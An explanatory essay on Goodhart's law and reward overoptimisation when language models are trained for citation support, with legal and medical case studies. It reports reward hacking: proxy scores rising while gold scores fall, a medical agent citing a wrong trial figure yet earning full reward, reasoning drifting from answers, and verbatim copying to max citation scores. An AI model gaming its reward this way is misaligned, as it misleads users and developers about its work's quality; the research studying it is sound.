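Economists call the general pattern multitasking, after work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. As Prendergast (1999) explains in a review, workers with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones that bring pay and away from the rest. Economists therefore expect employers to avoid explicit performance pay in complex jobs where workers can easily shift their effort. Writing legal answers is such a job, but a developer who uses reinforcement learning can't avoid explicit rewards, because the algorithm requires a numerical reward.

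Medical researchers face the same question about surrogate endpoints, such as a blood test result used in place of survival. In both medicine and AI evaluation, researchers can test a proxy convincingly by changing it and then measuring the goal.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. People now usually quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these failures into four forms, which often occur together.

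The regressional form arises because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. Suppose that a proxy equals the goal plus independent noise with a mean of zero, and that both follow a normal distribution. For an answer with a given proxy score, the expected value of the goal is

mean + (score − mean) × variance of goal ÷ (variance of goal + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, only half of any apparent gain is real. Reranking by citation recall on ASQA looks like an example, since human raters confirmed only about half of the automatic gain. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest form, because under these assumptions a higher score still means a better answer on average.

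That reassurance depends on very large errors being rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same sum of goal and error and find only a weak effect when the error is normally distributed. The effect can become strong if very large errors are common enough. In particular, if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options. Picking the top-scoring option then mostly means picking the one with the largest error. A supported share can't exceed 1, so this danger applies more to reward models, whose scores usually have no upper limit. The error in groundedness is also unlikely to be independent of accuracy, because outdated documents affect both. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to cases where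 the goal and the error are not independent.

In the extremal form, optimisation pushes a system out of the range in which the proxy worked. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons why the relationship between proxy and goal might fail there. Either people learned a simplified version of it that fits only ordinary cases, or the relationship itself changes outside that range. Among ordinary legal answers, a supported share of 0.9 may well indicate more careful work than 0.6. At 1.0, the best-scoring answers may include passages copied word for word, as when one system got an almost perfect citation score by copying out the top result. Such an answer doesn't use the model's ability to notice that the passage doesn't fit the question.

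The causal form occurs when someone intervenes on a measure that was correlated with the goal but did not cause it. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which does nothing for their learning. In law, answers about widely discussed doctrines tend to be both well supported and correct, because the retriever finds many good passages and the doctrines appeared often in the model's training data. A program that adds citations to finished answers raises groundedness but changes neither of those causes, so accuracy does not change.

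The adversarial form requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras and found that people had begun breeding the snakes. If law firms chose research tools by their groundedness scores, a vendor could add machine-written summaries of common legal answers to its document collection. Almost every answer would then have a supporting passage, and the score would rise even though the summaries were no more reliable than the answers they supported.

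*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post about an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to be about the regressional form. The second objection has some force, because ordinary measurement error exists whether or not anyone treats the measure as a target, and a definition of the law that includes it covers nearly every imperfect measure.

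The *Casey* answer doesn't fit any of the four forms very well either. It would have been wrong even if nobody had ever optimised a groundedness score. Deficiency describes the problem better. Optimisation becomes relevant later, if training on the score makes a model produce such answers more often.

### An experiment on overoptimisation

A developer can't work out from these forms how much optimisation is too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), at OpenAI, tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth.

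The gold model labelled pairs of responses by marking the one it scored higher. Gao, Schulman and Hilton generated 100,000 such comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

They optimised by reinforcement learning, with the proxy's score as the reward, and by best-of-*n* sampling, which is reranking with *n* responses to choose from. For both methods, they measured how far the optimised system had moved from the original with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two produce each response with the same probability and grows as they differ. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

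best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The original model's score is set to zero. The constants α and β differ between methods and depend on factors such as the proxy's size. The first term is the gain from optimisation, and the second is a loss that eventually exceeds it. By calculus, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1.

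With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-*n* curve gives these results:

| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing among 60,000 responses is hardly better than choosing among four. The proxy score would rise with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

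Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 before running the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, where the formula predicted the results well. They acknowledge that the reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxies and more data both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely improved on chance. The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one had less room to improve.

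Developers often add a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model moves away from its original behaviour. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, and it didn't produce a better gold score at any distance from the original model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the model much further from the original than best-of-*n* does for the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

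They link the constants to Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme. Regressional error accounts for the gap between α and the early slope of the proxy score. They expect that β, and thus the eventual decline, comes mostly from extremal error, which arises as responses move away from the kind the proxy was trained on. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they caution that the curves may not hold for models that can.

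### What later work has confirmed and revised

Overoptimisation also occurs when developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on preference pairs, as many now do. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's choices between answers as their gold standard and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results, with a typical error half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for length, a common source of contamination, didn't prevent the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

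Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit on KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

A developer therefore gains little from letting the model move further when comparisons are few, or from adding comparisons when the limit on movement is tight. They recommend increasing *K* in step with log *M*.

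The test of the rule used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of comparisons, *M*, was raised from 600 to 300,000, and the best gold score for each proxy was recorded on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses to choose from. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best scores, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √*M* and 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. A curve in log *M* explained 99.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable from 99.2%, and the evidence for the square root comes mainly from the two larger proxies. The pattern also held when random noise had reversed a third of the preference labels. Returns diminish steeply on any of the better-fitting curves. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log *M*) by only 40%.

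The theory behind the rule also suggests that a decline isn't inevitable. Aouad and colleagues show that the gain is achievable using a proxy that is the best estimate of the gold score the data allow. Optimising such a proxy harder eventually stops helping, but it doesn't lower the expected gold score. A trained reward model lacks that guarantee because it can give confident but wrong scores to responses unlike any in its data. Researchers have tried to fix this by combining several reward models or lowering uncertain scores. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that both reduce the problem, although Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that combining models doesn't eliminate it.

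All three experiments leave out the kind of mismatch that matters most for legal accuracy. In the two that trained reward models, the proxy learned from the gold model's own labels, so more data brought it closer to the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton say their main limitation is that the labels may differ from what people actually want. A groundedness scorer learns from labels for support, and more of them make it measure support more accurately. If its errors were the only problem, these curves would be a reasonable guide to how far a developer could optimize against it. But support can differ from truth, and more labels of the same kind don't reduce that difference. Combining several scorers doesn't help either, because accurate ones would all rate the outdated claim about *Casey* as supported by *Reynolds*.

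## Experiments that trained for support and measured truth

GopherCite, the 2022 DeepMind system that backs its answers with quotations, is closer to the problem in legal AI than the overoptimisation experiments are. Its developers trained it for support, then had people judge some of its answers for both support and truth (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). More recent studies mostly reward correct answers instead, and then measure support.

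### Training GopherCite to quote

GopherCite is a version of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The system sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search and collects up to ten pages. The model reads as much as it can of one page, then writes a short answer, the page's title and a quotation. It repeats this for the other pages to produce a set of candidate answers. Once the model starts a quotation, a program allows only tokens that continue a passage from the retrieved text. This is meant to stop the model from inventing quotations, although it can still pick a misleading one.

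No good collection of answers in this format existed, so the developers showed Gopher a few examples and had it write tens of thousands of answers. Paid raters picked the good ones, and the developers fine-tuned Gopher on about 5,000 of them.

Raters also compared pairs of answers to the same question, each with its quotation. They marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply, and as supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also had to mark an answer as unsupported "if you happen to know the answer is false". As written, this rule is stricter than only checking an answer against its quotation. A rater who knew about *Dobbs* should have marked the *Casey* answer as unsupported.

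But the raters were also told not to look anything up and to "assume that Wikipedia is always correct". A rater would therefore fail a false answer with a matching quotation only if they already knew it was false and trusted that knowledge over the quotation.

Raters then chose the better answer in each pair. If only one was both plausible and supported, they had to prefer it. Otherwise they could favour answers that were more helpful, took less reading or used more natural English.

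A 7-billion-parameter reward model learned to predict these choices from 33,242 pairs. People had rated 27,425 of the pairs, and the developers generated the other 5,817 from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which annotators had compared claims with Wikipedia. For example, the developers turned a claim into a yes-or-no question and attached the same quotation to a "yes" and a "no". The reward model's input included the quotation but not the rest of the page, so it had little chance of detecting quotations taken out of context.

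Menick and colleagues used the reward model for reranking and for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They tested the results on short factual questions from a dataset called Natural Questions and on ELI5's requests for explanations. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both supported and plausible:

| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
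| Reinforcement-trained model, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned model, best of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement-trained model, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so the margins of error are six to eight points. Reranking clearly improved the scores, but the order of the two reranked systems is uncertain. The human-written reference answers to Natural Questions, shown with a paragraph of evidence, scored 83.5%. GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when its best answer scored below a threshold. When it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were supported and plausible.

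GopherCite's answers were sometimes supported but not useful. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it replied that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and quoted a web page containing that sentence. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible. On ELI5, the reinforcement-trained model's answers became less plausible as the reward model chose from more candidates, which looks like a mild case of overoptimisation.

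### Support and truth on the same answers

Menick and colleagues then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that can lead models to repeat popular misconceptions. Raters judged the same answers in two ways. In one, raters saw each answer with its quotation and judged support and plausibility as before. In the other, raters saw the answer without its quotation, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers from the benchmark.

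In the second evaluation, an answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I don't know" was truthful. An answer counted as informative if it offered information relevant to the question, even if that information was false.

| | Prompted Gopher | GopherCite (fine-tuned, best of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and plausible | Not reported | 59.3% |
| Truthful and informative | 21.2% | 22.2% |
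| Truthful | 31.0% | 22.4% |
| Informative | 82.2% | 96.9% |

At least 36.9% of GopherCite's answers (59.3 − 22.4) were supported and plausible but not truthful, even if every truthful answer was also supported and plausible. Like the *Casey* answer, they were grounded but incorrect.

The fall in truthful answers from 31.0% for prompted Gopher to 22.4% for GopherCite appears to come from the loss of answers such as "I have no comment", which are truthful only because they claim nothing, rather than from GopherCite saying false things where Gopher said true ones. Subtracting the truthful and informative answers from all the truthful ones leaves 9.8% for prompted Gopher and 0.2% for GopherCite, a drop large enough to account for the entire fall.

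The developers had trained GopherCite to answer every question directly, and it did so here. It gave about as many useful true answers as prompted Gopher but more false ones. Of the informative answers, 26% were truthful for prompted Gopher and 23% for GopherCite. A lawyer would be worse off with the extra false answers than with refusals, because she would look elsewhere after a refusal but might not after a false answer with a genuine quotation.

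### True answers with nothing to quote

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted Wikipedia on the drink's advertising slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of *Fahrenheit 451*, Ray Bradbury's novel about a fireman whose job is to burn outlawed books and the houses they are hidden in. Raters marked both answers as supported and plausible.

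The raters' comments suggest they could see the claims weren't literally true, but they marked the claims as supported despite the instruction about known falsehoods. Menick and colleagues attribute this partly to training data that contained no such edge cases, and think more attention to these cases could narrow the gap.

One could object that these are trick questions. "Wings" is a good answer to a question about an advertisement, and a rater who read the question that way made no mistake. Part of the gap between support and truth may therefore come from disagreement about what the questions mean.

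Menick and colleagues also identify a problem that better raters wouldn't fix. GopherCite has to quote something, and probably nobody has published a page explaining that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings. It therefore has nothing to quote for the true answer, but it can quote the company's slogan to support the false one. When asked how much of their brain people typically use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", because the idea that people use only ten per cent is so popular that others have written articles to debunk it. Whether a system like this can give a true answer therefore depends partly on whether someone has published a correction.

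Negative claims are especially hard to support with a quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example that no U.S. president was ever an AI researcher. Supporting that claim would require a list of every president's occupations. The claim that no court has overruled a particular case has the same form.

They suggest debate as a partial remedy, in which a second model looks for quotations that count against the answer. This could expose selective quotation, and for the *Casey* answer, the second model would at least be looking for contrary authority such as *Dobbs*.

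### Limits of the GopherCite result

TruthfulQA's questions are adversarial, so the gap between 59.3% and 22.4% does not show how often supported answers are false in ordinary use. On Natural Questions, raters preferred GopherCite's answers to the human reference answers 49.5% of the time, counting ties as half. Most of those answers were probably correct, although the raters judged support and preference, not truth. Support did improve on these questions, which is useful if users check the quotations.

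The TruthfulQA comparison used the fine-tuned version of GopherCite with reranking, not the version trained by reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of 16 answers is fairly light optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 1.8 by the formula for best-of-*n* sampling. The result therefore doesn't show how heavier optimisation would affect the truth of the answers.

The baseline is also a weak control. Prompted Gopher used a question-answering prompt borrowed from work on GPT-3, while GopherCite had a search engine, fine-tuning and reranking. Any of these differences could have raised or lowered the number of true answers. A fairer test would compare the fine-tuned model's first answer with its best of 16, but the published comparison has no figure for the first answer. The experiment therefore shows that a system can score well on support and badly on truth, but not that selecting for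 support made the answers less true.

### Rewarding correct answers instead

When questions have an answer key, developers can reward the correct answer directly instead of the proxy. The model can then ignore its documents whenever it can reach the right answer without them.

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, studied this with a medical agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model. The agent searches clinical guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and abstracts of medical papers, then writes a summary of the evidence with numbered citations, followed by its answer. The researchers first fine-tuned it on about 38,000 examples written by stronger models and filtered for correct answers and support. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning, mostly on exam-style questions, rewarding only correct answers.

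During training, average accuracy on four medical benchmarks rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, while the share of claims that Chen and colleagues call fabricated rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. They count a claim as fabricated if it has no citation or if none of the passages it cites supports it. The label is harsh because it includes true claims that the model recalled without citing a source. GPT-5.5 made these judgements, and physicians who checked 300 of them agreed with 91.3%.

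One example concerns a 62-year-old man with diabetes and a previous heart attack. The agent correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin, a drug that lowers blood sugar and protects the heart. In its evidence summary, it stated that such drugs had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The actual reduction was 14%, and the 38% figure was for cardiovascular deaths. The agent had never retrieved the trial, but it received the full reward because its recommendation was right.

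GPT-5.5 also rated answers from 0 to 5 on five qualities. Training on correct answers lowered the rating for factual support from 3.25 to 2.82, but the average of the five ratings rose from 3.42 to 3.65 because correctness, relevance and consistency improved. A developer choosing between the two versions by their average would have picked the one with weaker support.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, found similar weaknesses in search agents that other researchers had trained for correct answers. They used a language model to judge whether the agents' reasoning after each search properly used the results. For Search-R1, the main agent they studied, the reasoning passed 56% of the time on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. They didn't measure this before reinforcement learning, so the figure doesn't show that the reward caused the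 problem. The medical study's comparison is stronger evidence because it follows one model through training.

A second version of Search-R1, also rewarded for correct formatting, shows that accuracy was a poor guide to whether its reasoning would pass. Its accuracy averaged 43.6% over seven question sets, against 43.1% for the original, but its reasoning passed only 36% of the time, against 61%. It often started another search without discussing what it had just found.

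The same drift can occur without any documents. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images. During reinforcement learning, accuracy rose, but the written reasoning agreed less and less with the final answers. The study measured whether the reasoning agreed with the answer, not whether a source supported it, so it bears only indirectly on groundedness. It suggests that rewarding the final answer can let the accompanying explanation become less consistent with that answer, whatever the explanation draws on.

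These results are the reverse of the *Casey* problem. In the earlier accuracy formula, ungrounded answers can have a high *u* when the model's training covered the subject well. Relying on that training probably works better for medical exams than for questions about last month's court decisions.

### Adding a reward for support

Chen and colleagues then changed the reward so that a correct answer earned credit only if the evidence summary was sound. With their settings, the reward for one attempt is

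reward = *AG* + 0.5*F* + 0.2*V* + 0.1*C*

*A* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. *F* measures support. An entailment model scores each claim against the passages cited for it, and *F* is the average score if every claim scores above 0.7. Otherwise, *F* is −0.5. *G* is a gate that equals 1 when *F* is positive and 0 otherwise. *V* is the share of searches that returned relevant text, and *C* is a penalty, between 0 and −1, that grows with the number of searches.

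Leaving *V* and *C* aside, and supposing that well-supported claims average 0.9, the reward works out as follows:

| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Every claim supported** | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| **At least one claim unsupported** | −0.25 | −0.25 |

A wrong answer with full support earns a higher reward than a right answer with a single unsupported claim. If the agent had found only pre-*Dobbs* opinions, this reward would favour the outdated rule over a correct answer from memory. However, the agent runs its own searches, so it could earn the top reward by searching again and finding *Dobbs*, and the answer key gives it a reason to do so.

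With this reward, 4.7% of claims were fabricated, compared with 31.8% under the reward for correct answers alone. Accuracy was 75.1% and 74.6%, respectively, a difference about the size of the variation between training runs. Removing only the gate raised the share of fabricated claims to 12.8%. A 14-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern.

The extra support also seems to have made the advice safer. On simulated patient consultations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, GPT-5.5's safety score rose from 51.3 to 64.5 out of 100, while its accuracy score barely changed. This is a reason to value support even when it doesn't improve accuracy, although a language model's safety ratings are weaker evidence than patient outcomes.

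Zhou and colleagues added a much smaller reward for faithful use of the retrieved text, 0.05 compared with 1 for a correct answer. Average accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and the share of reasoning that passed rose from 61% to 70%. The accuracy gain is small, but three further training runs gave similar accuracy, between 44.2% and 44.6%.

The gain in faithfulness is harder to trust because the same model supplied the reward and scored the results. Some of the gain may come from reasoning that this model wrongly scores as faithful. The medical study avoided this problem by using a small entailment model for training and GPT-5.5 for evaluation.

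In both studies, the researchers kept rewarding correct answers after they added the reward for support, so their results don't show what happens when support is the only reward. GopherCite's training comes closer to that case. So does the test in which Gao, Yen and colleagues reranked answers by citation recall and saw little change in correctness. But neither directly tests reinforcement learning on groundedness alone.

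The distinction matters in law, where a question about a client's case usually has no answer key. A developer who therefore trains for groundedness gives up the part of the reward that kept these agents accurate.

### How strongly to reward support

Even with an answer key, too much weight on support can reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues varied the weight on *F* and compared the agent's claims with those that physicians thought a good summary should contain:

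| Weight on support | Accuracy | Match with physicians' claims (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gate) | 74.6% | 58.7 |
| 0.2 | 74.9% | 72.4 |
| 0.5 | 75.1% | 82.6 |
| 0.8 | 74.7% | 85.5 |
| 1.0 | 74.1% | 86.2 |

The summaries kept improving while accuracy peaked and then fell by one point. The researchers attribute this to hedging, but such a small drop is suggestive at best.

Timing made a clearer difference in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, who first rewarded only correct answers and then phased in a reward for faithfulness. Applying the full faithfulness reward from the start raised the share of reasoning that passed from 70% to 77%, but lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 43.3%. They describe this as a form of reward hacking that kept the model from exploring other ways to reach an answer. Giving the faithfulness reward a weight above 0.05 also hurt performance. Still, 43.3% is no lower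 than the 43.1% that Search-R1 achieved without any such reward, so the model lost only a potential gain in accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues had mixed results with images too. Rewarding consistency made the models' reasoning match their answers again. But when they combined this reward with training examples with misleading captions, training became unstable and the models risked relying on shortcuts.

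### When the evidence is bad

Chen and colleagues also gave their trained agents evidence retrieved for other, randomly chosen questions, or none at all:

| Training | Normal evidence | Irrelevant evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Reward for correct answers | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Reward for correct answers and support | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

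The two reinforcement-trained agents were almost equally accurate with normal evidence, but the one trained for support was 11 points less accurate than the other when the evidence was irrelevant. The figures for normal evidence are identical to the averages on the full benchmarks, while the other figures come from a sample of 800 questions, so the exact size of each drop in accuracy from normal evidence is uncertain. The 11-point gap is more reliable because both agents were given the same questions.

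Chen and colleagues take the drop as proof that the agent trained for support uses its evidence, as they intended. It also means this agent loses more when retrieval fails. Irrelevant passages are a fairly gentle test, since a model has some chance of noticing that a passage about asthma doesn't answer a question about diabetes. An overruled case on exactly the right legal question has no such mismatch, and the experiment didn't include evidence of that kind.

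## How a legal answer can follow its sources and be wrong

A law library contains many texts that address the right question but are no longer law. Magesh and colleagues point out that evaluations of general-purpose RAG systems often assume that every retrievable document is true, authoritative and applicable. Legal databases don't fit that assumption, because lawyers also need to read overruled cases, repealed statutes and losing arguments. According to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on the design of legal retrieval systems, legal AI used to invent citations when it lacked retrieval, but with retrieval it tends to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete.

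### Checking a passage and checking a document

Whether a groundedness check catches such an error depends partly on how much the checker reads. A passage-level check compares each claim with the excerpt that the model used, while a whole-document check compares it with the entire opinion, statute or article to find anything that undercuts the claim.

Magesh and colleagues graded answers by hand and ran neither check, so the verdicts below on what the checks would have caught are inferred from the published answers and the cited opinions. The tools listed the documents they had retrieved, but not which parts the model received. The verdicts therefore assume that the model received the excerpt its answer follows most closely, and that the checker is careful.

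| Source of the error | Would a passage-level check catch it? | Would a whole-document check catch it? | What else must the checker know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection lacks a recent change. | No | No | The new text and the date it took effect |
| The retriever returns the wrong jurisdiction or period. | Rarely | Only if the checker compares the document's court, statute and date with the question | Which law governs the question |
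| An exception or contrary authority is missing. | No | Only if the same document contains it | The other authorities, and which of them prevail |
| The passage reports a party's argument or a lower court's view. | Only if the excerpt identifies the speaker | Usually | How courts of different rank relate |
| The source describes a rule that a court has since overruled. | No | Only if the same document records the overruling | What later courts did |
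| The question contains a false premise. | Only if the answer repeats the premise as a claim | Rarely more than the passage check | The facts that the question takes for granted |

### Out-of-date collections

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested language models on 312 questions about German statutes whose answers depend on the date. In one question, a tenant objects to a notice of termination by email on 20 February 2025. Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the German Civil Code required a written objection, which meant one signed by hand. Since 1 January 2025, it has required only "text form", which includes email.

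A tool with the old version in its collection would answer that the tenant's objection is invalid. It would quote the section accurately, and reading the whole section would make the wrong answer seem correct.

Replacing every old text with the current one causes the opposite error. In another of the questions, set on 3 March 2017, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver who seems drunk, without asking an available judge for an order. The law at the time required a judge's order unless the delay would endanger the evidence, so the officer acted unlawfully. Since 24 August 2017, the police have been able to order such samples themselves in certain traffic cases. A tool whose collection contains only current law would therefore find support for calling the officer's order lawful.

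The version of a law in force on the date of the facts governs. Prior and colleagues built two retrieval systems that extract this date from the question and search only the versions valid on it. Both substantially improved the answers to every type of question. Ordinary web search helped less reliably and tended to favour current law when the facts were old. The questions came from a language-model pipeline that looked for amendments, and experts validated its output. The study therefore shows how much dates matter when the law has changed, but not how often lawyers meet such questions.

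For the large American publishers, finding the right document is probably a more common problem than not having it in the collection. Magesh and colleagues say that Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research had access, in principle, to all the documents needed to answer any question in the study.

### The wrong document for the question

*Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) lists several questions that text similarity can't settle, including whether a provision was valid on a given date and which larger part of a statute determines its scope. The paper argues for a particular design of retrieval system, but the errors that Magesh and colleagues documented are consistent with its claim about text similarity. When asked about certain deadlines under Bankruptcy Rule 4004, Lexis+ AI described and cited a case about deadlines in tax court. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which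 concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.

If an answer correctly identifies a deadline as a tax deadline, the cited case supports every claim, but the answer addresses a different question. If it presents the deadline as a bankruptcy rule, a careful check against the cited passage should fail it, as long as the excerpt shows which statute the judge was discussing.

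Jurisdiction is harder to see in an excerpt. Each federal appeals court covers one region, or circuit, and the courts sometimes disagree about the same statute. One question in the study was whether the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers in the Sixth Circuit to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. An opinion from another circuit could match every important word of that question. Its first page would name the court, but the checker would still have to know that the decision doesn't bind courts in the Sixth Circuit.

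Sometimes a search goes wrong because no one has identified the legal issue. One bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a death in a plane crash. The issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches articles by the company's lawyers, retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. Magesh and colleagues think the tool probably searched before doing the analysis a lawyer would do first. A groundedness score doesn't reveal this error, because the scorer starts from whatever the search returned.

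### Missing exceptions and contrary authority

In spring 2024, Ask Practical Law AI stated that the law could bar people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The article it cited described a federal ban on possession but, as Magesh and colleagues explain, then reported after a "However" that the Fifth Circuit had held the ban unconstitutional in *United States v. Rahimi*. An excerpt ending before the "However" would have supported the answer, even though the full article contradicted it.

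In June 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit's decision, so an answer that was wrong in April was much closer to the law by July, although its text and source had not changed.

An answer can also cite contrary authority but give it too little weight. Lexis+ AI stated that the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, had not definitively decided what an employee must prove about causation in a claim of retaliation for taking family or medical leave. It cited *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.* for one standard and two trial-court decisions from 2019 and 2020 for another. Magesh and colleagues marked this as wrong because *Lapham* was the most recent controlling case, and the other two decisions were older and came from lower courts.

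A passage-level check would probably pass the sentences about the individual cases, but the answer wrongly gives the cases equal authority. Reading *Lapham* in full should expose this mistake if the checker knows that a trial court can't unsettle a question its own appeals court has decided.

### Whose view the passage reports

*Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007) was a dispute about Second Life, an online virtual world run by the defendant, Linden. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered that the court had "recognized participants' full intellectual property protection" for the digital content they created or owned. The court did not recognize that protection. The judge was describing a promise by Linden, which had "announced that it would recognize" it.

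This error is on the border between following a source and misreading it. If the excerpt includes "Linden announced", a careful passage-level check should reject the claim. A similarity measure might accept it because the answer repeats most of the sentence. An AI judge as lenient as GPT-4o was in the tests described earlier might also accept it. If the system had split the opinion so that the excerpt left out the company's name, even a careful checker could have missed the error. A check of the full document should catch it, because the opinion identifies Linden as the defendant. The checker needs to know only that judges recount the parties' conduct and arguments without endorsing them.

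Appeal decisions cause a similar difficulty because judges usually summarise the ruling under review before they reverse it. In *Chizmar v. Mackie* (1995), a trial court had refused damages for emotional harm from a misdiagnosis that caused no physical injury. The Alaska Supreme Court reversed and let a jury consider the question, but Westlaw's tool attributed the trial court's view to the Supreme Court. It made the same mistake with *Doo v. Packwood* (1968), where a trial court had found a ban on running a grocery store unenforceable and the appeals court had reversed. In each case, an excerpt from the judges' summary could support the wrong answer, but the rest of the opinion contradicts it.

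Even checking an answer against an entire opinion can miss an error if the same court later overruled that opinion. Westlaw's tool reported a Ninth Circuit panel's holding on whether a state could take the interest from lawyers' trust accounts, but a larger group of the court's judges, sitting en banc, had overruled the panel. If the tool relied on the panel's opinion, the whole document supported the answer, so the check would not have caught the error.

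Magesh and colleagues graded by hand partly because language models can't reliably distinguish a holding from dicta, the remarks in an opinion that weren't necessary to decide the case. An automated grader could therefore treat a judge's aside as sufficient support for a rule.

### Overruled rules in good sources

In *In re Arturo D.* (2002), the California Supreme Court let police search a car for identification without a warrant if a driver stopped for a traffic offence couldn't produce any. The court overruled that rule in *People v. Lopez* (2019), but Lexis+ AI presented it as current and cited *Lopez*. According to its answer, officers could reasonably carry out a limited search of places where "the driver may have hidden a wallet", and the court had upheld such a search in *Arturo D.*

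In *People v. Lopez*, Justice Kruger (2019) had to explain the old rule before rejecting it. She wrote that the earlier court had upheld both searches it reviewed, and quoted its standard, which let officers look wherever documents "reasonably may be expected to be found". She also set out the earlier court's reasons over several pages. Excerpts from those pages would support most of what Lexis+ AI said.

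The closest match to the wording about a wallet is in a footnote where Kruger quotes the dissenting judges, who read *Arturo D.* as covering only places where a driver "might quickly put or toss a wallet or similar container". Kruger replied that the standard was considerably broader. Lexis+ AI may therefore have combined an overruled rule with the dissenters' narrower version of it. Magesh and colleagues don't make this comparison, and similar wording doesn't prove where the answer came from.

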